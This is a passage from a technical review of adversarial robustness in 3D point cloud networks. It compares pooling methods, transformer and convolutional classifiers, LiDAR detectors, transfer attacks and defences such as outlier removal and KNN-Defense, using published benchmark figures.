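| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum (the default) | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Attention, three versions | 73.5% to 75.1% | 22.1% to 25.4% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Each fixed pooling rule causes a different problem during adversarial training. With median pooling, the attack needs many steps to raise the loss, so a seven-step attack produces only weak training examples. Max pooling sends the gradient for each feature back to a single point, so the network learns nothing about that feature from the other 1,023 points. Sum pooling lets every point contribute, but it gives perturbed points the same weight as the rest, and clean accuracy falls.

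DeepSym, the paper's proposed method, sorts each feature's values across all points and passes the sorted list through a small network. Sorting makes the result independent of point order, as pooling requires, and the network learns how much weight to give the largest value, the second largest and so on. When training used 20 attack steps instead of seven, DeepSym reached 47.0% and max pooling about 18.5%.

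Attention pooling gives each point a learned weight and adds up the weighted features. Its two simpler versions use the same weight for all of a point's features. Sun and colleagues give this as the reason attention pooling does little better than a plain sum. It still beat max pooling by at least six percentage points, so a layer that computes its weights from the input does not always reduce robustness. This is only indirect evidence about PCT, because attention pooling acts once at the end of the network, while self-attention repeatedly mixes features between points.

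The study also shows that a weak attack can reverse the ranking of pooling methods. Median pooling had the highest robust accuracy under single-step FGSM (77.6%, compared with 44.4% for sum pooling) but the lowest under 200 steps of PGD.

PointNet with max pooling had 16.1% robust accuracy in the 2020 study and 37.9% in the 2021 study, although both used the same data set, budget and number of attack steps. The 2020 networks trained on randomly rotated objects, which makes the task harder and probably explains part of the difference. The 22-point difference is twice PCT's lead over PointNet in the 2021 comparison, so robust accuracies from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking point cloud networks.

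Pooling probably does not explain the 2021 ranking, since all three networks use the same kind of final pooling over 1,024 features. It could matter in a comparison with Point Transformer, which averages the features of its last few points. An average behaves more like a sum than a maximum, so isolating the effect of attention would require using the same pooling in every network.

### Part segmentation

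Sun and colleagues also used the same budget of 0.05 to attack networks that label the parts of objects in ShapeNet Part. They measured mean intersection-over-union, which compares the predicted parts with the true ones and gives 100 for a perfect match.

| Network | Attacked, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 32.5 | 79.2 | 62.7 |
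| DGCNN | 42.0 | 82.9 | 69.5 |
| PCT | 34.6 | 82.6 | 67.8 |

DGCNN is again the most robust, but after adversarial training it leads PCT by only 1.7 points. If attention spread enough damage to explain the 13-point gap in classification, one might expect a larger gap here too, since the attack can change the label of every point.

ShapeNet Part may hide the difference, however, because its objects all face the same way. A network can learn that points in the lower half of a chair usually belong to its legs, and moving a point by 0.05 rarely takes it out of that region. The networks also receive the object's category as an input, which the attacker can't change. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how robust the networks are when segmenting whole rooms or streets, the main use of Point Transformer V3.

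### LiDAR detection

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attacked four detectors that find road users in lidar scans. FocalFormer3D has a transformer in its detection head, the part that predicts boxes around objects. CenterPoint has a convolutional head that locates the centres of objects. Both first divide space into voxels, while the other two, PillarNeSt and PointPillars, divide it into vertical columns called pillars.

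The main white-box attack shifts, adds or removes points to lower a score that combines the detector's class probability with the predicted quality of its box. The table shows how much of its average precision, the standard detection score, each detector lost on the nuScenes driving data set. Vulnerable road users are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| Detector | Shifted points, cars | Shifted points, vulnerable road users | Added points, cars | Removed points, cars |
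|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9% | 81.5% | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| CenterPoint | 65.5% | 85.8% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2% | 38.9% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| PointPillars | 10.0% | 23.9% | 85.4% | 25.9% |

Chandorkar and colleagues found that FocalFormer3D missed many objects when the attack shifted points. They attribute this to its global attention, which they say lets noise from distant points reach the features of real objects. Sun and colleagues make the same argument about PCT, but the FocalFormer3D results do not isolate the effect of attention. CenterPoint, which has no transformer head, lost a larger share of its precision under the same attack, although confidence in car detections fell more for FocalFormer3D (59.2%, against 41.8% for CenterPoint).

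The encoder appears to matter more than the head. Moving points degraded the voxel detectors more than the pillar detectors, while adding points degraded the pillar detectors more. FocalFormer3D applies attention only after an encoder has processed the raw points, so its results would not carry over directly to Point Transformer even if attention were clearly the cause.

### Results for Point Transformer

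In *Eidos*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked PointNet, DGCNN and a network they call "Point-Transformer", and did not adversarially train any of them. The last is probably not the Point Transformer of Zhao and colleagues, because they took it from the code for Point-BERT, a separate transformer project, and not from Zhao and colleagues' code.

The Eidos attack first follows the gradient until the network makes a mistake. It then makes the change less visible while moving at right angles to the gradient, so that the network keeps making the mistake. The paper compares Eidos with three earlier attacks on 1,000 ModelNet40 objects. The last two rows give the average Euclidean length of the change to the whole cloud.

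| Measure | PointNet | DGCNN | "Point-Transformer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, GeoA-3 | 97% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Attack success rate, GSDA | 97% | 100% | 61.8% |
| Attack success rate, SI-Adv | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success rate, Eidos | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Length of change, SI-Adv | 0.65 | 3.11 | 1.21 |
| Length of change, Eidos | 0.34 | 2.37 | 0.69 |

The transformer looks fairly robust to GeoA-3 and GSDA, but the other two attacks fool it every time. Zhang and colleagues say GeoA-3 and GSDA succeed less often because, with a reasonable amount of computation, they don't find a good balance between fooling the network and hiding the change. Their lower success rates therefore reflect the limits of the attacks more than the robustness of the network.

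The lengths of the changes are more informative. Both fully successful attacks used the largest changes on DGCNN and the smallest on PointNet, with the transformer in between. Sun and colleagues found the same order on ModelNet40 after adversarial training. But Eidos minimises several measures of visibility together, so the lengths are not the smallest possible. The order is also different by Hausdorff distance, which depends on the point that moves farthest from the original surface. By that measure, Eidos made its smallest changes on the transformer.

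A limited search found no white-box results or adversarially trained networks for Zhao and colleagues' Point Transformer, or its versions V2 and V3, in classification, segmentation or LiDAR detection. Such results may exist, but the PCT figures can't be used in their place. If Sun and colleagues' explanation is right, Point Transformer and V2 should behave more like DGCNN because they attend within small neighbourhoods, while V3 should behave more like PCT on small objects, where its attention covers every point. Testing this would require a gradient-free attack as well as PGD, because gradients do not show when a small shift will change a point's neighbours or its place in V3's ordering.

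## Transferred attacks and defences on point cloud transformers

White-box results for Zhao and colleagues' Point Transformer seem to be missing, but two 2025 studies tested transfer attacks on a network of that name. One found it about as hard to fool as a non-transformer network, while the other found it much easier to fool.

### Attacks made on DGCNN

In *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) computed attacks on DGCNN using objects from ShapeNet Part, then tested the altered clouds on four other networks. Two of these, Point Transformer and PCT, are transformers. The other two are CurveNet, which links points into curves across an object, and Mamba3D, a state-space model that processes points as a sequence.

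The attacks could move each coordinate by up to 0.18. If the clouds are about two units across, as in the tests by Sun and colleagues, that limit is more than three times the 0.05 at which people could only just recognise the objects.

The study's new attack, MAT-Adv, represents an object as 128 spheres that fill its interior. It moves the spheres and changes their sizes and features, then rebuilds a cloud of 1,024 points from them. Changing the underlying shape is meant to make the attack depend less on the source network than moving individual points would. Rebuilding clouds without an attack lowered the accuracy of four networks by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the rebuilding probably causes few of the errors.

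Across MAT-Adv and three earlier attacks, the success rate was 12.0% to 16.4% on Point Transformer, 8.9% to 21.8% on PCT, 9.3% to 15.8% on CurveNet and 33.7% to 60.1% on Mamba3D. The transformers therefore had no clear advantage over CurveNet. Each attack fooled Point Transformer slightly more often than CurveNet at a budget of 0.18, but three of the four fooled it less often at 0.45. In a separate test with the same source, data set and budget, the four attacks fooled PointNet, an older network, on 14.5% of objects on average, only slightly more than the 14.1% for Point Transformer.

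These rates are weak evidence of white-box robustness, because a transfer attack can fail when the source model is a poor match for the target. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, tested nine attacks on ModelNet40 at a budget of 0.18. Attacks made on DGCNN fooled PCT on 5.7% to 45.7% of objects, while the same methods fooled it on 88.8% to 100% when they used PCT's own gradients.

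### Stronger transfer attacks

An attack can transfer better if it disrupts features that many networks use. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, observed that different networks rely on similar parts of an object, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. Their attack, CFG, uses gradients to find the features in a middle layer of the source network that most affect its output, then changes the point cloud to suppress them. When attacks generated on PointNet were tested against DGCNN with a perturbation budget of 0.18, adding this step raised their success rate from 2.4% to 39.3%.

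CoSA, the attack introduced in the 2026 study, compresses each point cloud into a short vector and approximates that vector by combining five typical examples of the object's class. It then alters those examples along three shared directions and converts the result back into points. Most of the improvement over attacking the compressed vector alone comes from using the typical examples. Against PCT, the success rate was 18.5% with the compressed vector alone, 45.9% with the typical examples added, and 48.8% with the full method.

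The table shows the success rate of each study's own attack. One of these attacks, CageAttack, surrounds an object with a mesh and moves the mesh's corners to bend the object smoothly (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*). A dash means the study reports no result for that network or used it as the source.

| Attack | Data set | Source | Budget | Point Transformer | PCT | CurveNet | DGCNN |
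|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAT-Adv | ShapeNet Part | DGCNN | 0.18 | 16.4% | 21.8% | 15.8% | – |
| MAT-Adv | ShapeNet Part | DGCNN | 0.45 | 23.6% | 29.5% | 24.7% | – |
| CFG | ModelNet40 | PointNet | 0.18 | 65.6% | 30.4% | 29.2% | 39.3% |
| CFG | ModelNet40 | PointNet | 0.45 | 84.7% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 49.3% |
| CFG | ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 0.18 | 67.0% | 63.6% | 64.5% | 58.3% |
| CoSA | ModelNet40 | PointNet | 0.18 | – | 48.8% | – | 55.1% |
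| CoSA | ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 0.18 | – | 45.7% | – | – |
| CoSA | ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 0.18 | – | 73.6% | – | 66.2% |
| CageAttack | ModelNet40 | PointNet | None fixed | – | 43.8% | – | 68.6% |

Comparisons are safest within a row. PF-Attack, an earlier method, fooled Point Transformer on 12.1% of objects in the MAT-Adv tests and 49.9% in the CFG tests, both at a budget of 0.18. The two tests used different data sets and sources, and may have used different networks, since more than one design is called Point Transformer. The CageAttack row is the least comparable, because that study set each attack to reach its highest success rate instead of fixing a budget. The target is also labelled "Point Transformer (PCT)", so it is unclear which network was attacked.

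Some of the figures may not be independent, because their agreement across studies looks more like reuse of published numbers than replication. The 2026 study reports that MAT-Adv attacks transferred from DGCNN to PCT on ModelNet40 succeed 21.8% of the time at a budget of 0.18 and 29.5% at 0.45. The MAT-Adv study reports the same two figures for ShapeNet Part, and the success rates on DGCNN itself also match. The 2025 and 2026 studies also report identical ModelNet40 results for CFG attacks transferred from PointNet to PCT and DGCNN.

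Pang and colleagues report testing on 250 ModelNet40 objects, which would give most of the CFG rates a standard error of about three percentage points. The size of the test set is uncertain, however, because they also report a rate of 0.2% for one weak attack on Point Transformer, and 0.2% of 250 is half an object.

### What the transfer results suggest about attention

The CFG results are the strongest sign of a weakness in Point Transformer. On ModelNet40 at a budget of 0.18, CFG and PF-Attack each fooled Point Transformer more than twice as often as they fooled PCT or CurveNet. Errors on clean objects don't explain this difference, since the weak attack above almost never succeeded.

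This result doesn't fit Sun and colleagues' explanation, which implies that Point Transformer should behave more like DGCNN than PCT does because it attends within small neighbourhoods. But it isn't a direct test, because all these attacks were transferred from PointNet. CFG fooled PointConv, a convolutional network, just as easily (68.1%), and Pang and colleagues suggest this is because PointConv and PointNet share weaknesses. Point Transformer may share weaknesses with PointNet too. On ScanObjectNN, Point Transformer's rate was only 2.5 points above CurveNet's.

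PCT's robustness relative to DGCNN depends on the dataset. In the CoSA study, seven of the nine attacks made on PointNet fooled DGCNN more often than PCT on ModelNet40, at a budget of 0.18. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, eight of the nine fooled PCT more often. The counts were the same when the attacks were made on PointMamba, a state-space model, so the reversal isn't specific to attacks from PointNet. PCT also compared less favourably on real scans in Sun and colleagues' white-box tests.

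Features other than attention also matter, as the high rates on Mamba3D show. In the CageAttack study, PointMLP, which uses simple layers without self-attention, was harder to fool than the transformer. Of ten attacks generated on DGCNN for ModelNet40, eight succeeded less often on PointMLP than on the transformer.

### How the defences work

Most defences for point clouds try to repair the cloud before the network classifies it. The simplest is random sampling, which deletes some of the points, commonly 500 of 1,024, in the hope of removing some of the attacker's changes.

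Statistical outlier removal looks for isolated points. It calculates each point's average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours and deletes the point if this distance exceeds

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances across the cloud, and α controls how strict the test is. With μ = 0.03, σ = 0.01 and α = 1.1, the cutoff is 0.041. This catches a point that has moved far from the surface on its own, but an attack that bends a whole region smoothly may leave the distances almost unchanged.

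Some defences fill in or rebuild the point cloud after removing outliers. DUP-Net uses a network to make the cloud denser. IF-Defense uses a network trained on clean shapes to estimate the object's surface, from which it can sample new points.

Diffusion purification instead adds noise to the cloud step by step and uses a trained model to reverse the process, so that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. Ada3Diff, for example, first estimates how far the attack has distorted each point. Another approach, used by APC (2026), adds a learned counter-perturbation to offset the attacker's changes.

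*KNN-Defense* (Jamali, Mahdizadeh Sani et al., 2025) classifies an attacked point cloud without modifying it. The defence compares the features that the network extracts from the cloud with those of every training object. It then takes the most similar training objects (10 for PCT and 15 for DGCNN), averages the class probabilities that the network gives them, and chooses the class with the highest average. This works as long as the attack leaves the cloud's features close to those of the correct class.

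### Gains on PCT and DGCNN

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison, testing eight networks against eleven attacks on ModelNet40. The attacker computed all attacks on a separate PointNet and could shift coordinates by up to 0.16, add 100 points or remove 200. The table averages the published accuracies over the eleven attacks.

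| Defence | DGCNN, clean | PCT, clean | DGCNN, attacked | PCT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| Outlier removal | 88.6% | 88.4% | 72.7% | 76.2% |
| IF-Defense | 87.9% | 88.3% | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Combined defence | 88.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 79.8% |

Outlier removal helped PCT more than DGCNN, adding 8.1 points compared with 4.8. Much of the difference comes from attacks where it did not help DGCNN. Under PGD, for example, it raised PCT's accuracy from 32.3% to 38.9% but lowered DGCNN's from 19.0% to 18.0%. Surface reconstruction helped both networks about equally.

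The combined defence uses outlier removal, reconstruction and training on several kinds of attack. It worked better for DGCNN than for PCT, partly because it lowered PCT's clean accuracy by almost seven points. Ji and colleagues also list results for the training step alone, but two of PCT's eleven figures are identical to its figures for IF-Defense. This may be a copying error, so those results don't support a reliable comparison of the networks.

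Jamali and colleagues attacked PCT and DGCNN more directly. Without a defence, some attacks reduced accuracy to almost zero. The table shows two of their untargeted attacks. One removes the 200 points that seem most important, and the other, AOF, shifts points by changing the broad, low-frequency parts of the shape.

| Defence | DGCNN, 200 points removed | PCT, 200 points removed | DGCNN, AOF | PCT, AOF |
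|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Random sampling | 56.7% | 74.6% | 38.1% | 22.0% |
| Outlier removal | 68.1% | 71.0% | 29.7% | 19.0% |
| DUP-Net | 35.8% | 63.9% | 13.9% | 38.5% |
| IF-Defense | 74.0% | 75.5% | 71.8% | 68.1% |
| KNN-Defense | 77.4% | 83.2% | 68.6% | 59.9% |

Against point removal, KNN-Defense's headline gains over IF-Defense are 3.44 percentage points on DGCNN and 7.74 on PCT. Compared with no defence, the gains are 14.4 and 17.2 percentage points, so PCT improves by about three points more than DGCNN instead of four.

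PCT's larger gain does not extend to attacks that shift points. Under AOF, KNN-Defense raised DGCNN's accuracy by 68.6 percentage points and PCT's by 57.7, and IF-Defense did better on both. The simpler defences are even less consistent. Against point removal, random sampling helped PCT but hurt DGCNN, while under AOF it helped DGCNN much more than PCT. DUP-Net was a poor choice for DGCNN in these tests because it reduced accuracy on clean objects from 91.9% to 53.8%, compared with a drop from 92.4% to 87.4% for PCT.

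Neither study tested diffusion purification or a learned counter-perturbation, so their results don't show whether those methods help transformers more than DGCNN.

### Attacks that get past the defences

A defence that works against one attack may do little against another. When CoSA was transferred from PointNet at a budget of 0.18, outlier removal lowered its success rate on PCT from 48.8% to 35.1% but left it at about 55% on DGCNN. Against CFG, the same defence slightly raised the success rate on both networks. Ji and colleagues note that a defence can itself cause errors by changing a cloud's shape, which may outweigh its benefit when the transferred attack is weak.

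CageAttack is a harder test for defences because it leaves few isolated points to remove. In direct attacks on ModelNet40 without a defence, it fooled both DGCNN and the transformer on every object. IF-Defense, which reconstructs the point cloud, lowered its success rate to 37.2% on DGCNN but only to 71.6% on the transformer. With this defence, eight of the ten attacks tested succeeded more often on the transformer than on DGCNN. This is some evidence that reconstruction protects transformers less well from direct attacks, but the attacks had no fixed limit on how much they could change an input, so they may have changed the transformer's inputs more.

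These results are also all for attackers who do not adapt to the defence. Ji and colleagues made this a rule of their benchmark. Jamali and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about KNN-Defense, and the CoSA and CageAttack studies applied defences to attacks designed without taking them into account. The figures therefore measure how well the defences repair existing adversarial clouds, not how well they would withstand attackers who knew about them.

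An attacker who knew the defence could optimise against the classifier and defence together. To defeat outlier removal, the attacker could keep neighbouring points close together. To defeat KNN-Defense, they could move the object's features towards those of training objects from another class. Reconstruction might make gradients harder to compute, but the attacker could approximate them or use a gradient-free search. Caution is warranted because, on images, an attack that allowed for JPEG compression undid most of the protection that compression had given ResNet50.

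Sun and colleagues' adversarially trained PCT faced a stricter test, because their attack used the defended network's own gradients.

### Natural corruption is a different test

Point clouds can also be corrupted without an attacker. Sensors add noise, one object may hide part of another, and objects may appear at unfamiliar angles or sizes. Benchmarks such as ModelNet-C measure accuracy under these corruptions, which do not depend on the network, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the changes most likely to make a network fail.

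Jamali and colleagues found that random sampling lowered PCT's accuracy on clean objects only from 92.4% to 91.7%, while removing 200 points chosen by the attack lowered it to 66.0%. DGCNN's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.1% with random sampling and to 63.0% under the attack. A network that copes well with randomly missing points may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses which points to remove.

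*Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer* (2024) describes a transformer designed to withstand natural corruption. The word "adversarial" in the title refers to a training step that suppresses features the network relies on heavily, so that it learns to use others. The corruption results do not show how well the network would resist an attacker who optimised perturbations against it.
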